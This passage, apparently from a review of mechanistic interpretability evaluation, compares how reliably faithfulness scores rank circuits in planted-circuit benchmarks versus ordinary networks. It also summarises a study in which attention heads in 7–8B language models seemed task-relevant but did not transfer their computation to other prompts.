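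Geng and colleagues compared the two settings, which is rare. Under resampling, faithfulness misranked 18.0% of pairs from search methods in the ordinary networks and 8.7% in InterpBench. Part of this gap comes from ties, which count as correctly handled. About 38% of the InterpBench pairs had equal held-out agreement, compared with 15% in the ordinary networks. Without these ties, the rates are 14% in InterpBench and 21% in the ordinary networks. The tasks and candidate circuits also differ, so the remaining gap can't be attributed to how the networks were made. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that an evaluation score will be as reliable in a language model as on planted circuits.

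A good result on planted circuits shows only that the method and its code can find a clear circuit when the ablation and the set of components are known. It gives researchers a reason to try the method on a larger model, but evidence about that model has to come from experiments on it, such as comparisons with random circuits, interventions on new prompts, and predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

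*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows why one kind of evidence from a large model may not be enough. Quirke studied attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, disabling five heads damaged answers to questions about adding and subtracting times much more than it damaged other answers. Restoring the leading head's normal activation at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage, and a classifier could read task information from the selected heads.

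These results suggest that the head's output specifies which operation to perform, but a test by Quirke did not support this. Quirke moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21. In a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, the equivalent rise was 1.34. The activation seems to have carried general information about the prompt rather than an instruction to add.

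Across the roughly eight combinations of model and task that received the full test, no selected set of heads cleanly transferred a computation to another prompt. The procedure did detect known transferable signals in a separate test with incomplete prompts. But in small networks trained to add and subtract, it found a signal that could override the prompt's own operation in only one of three training runs. The method may therefore miss some signals, so the result does not prove that the heads play no part in choosing the computation.
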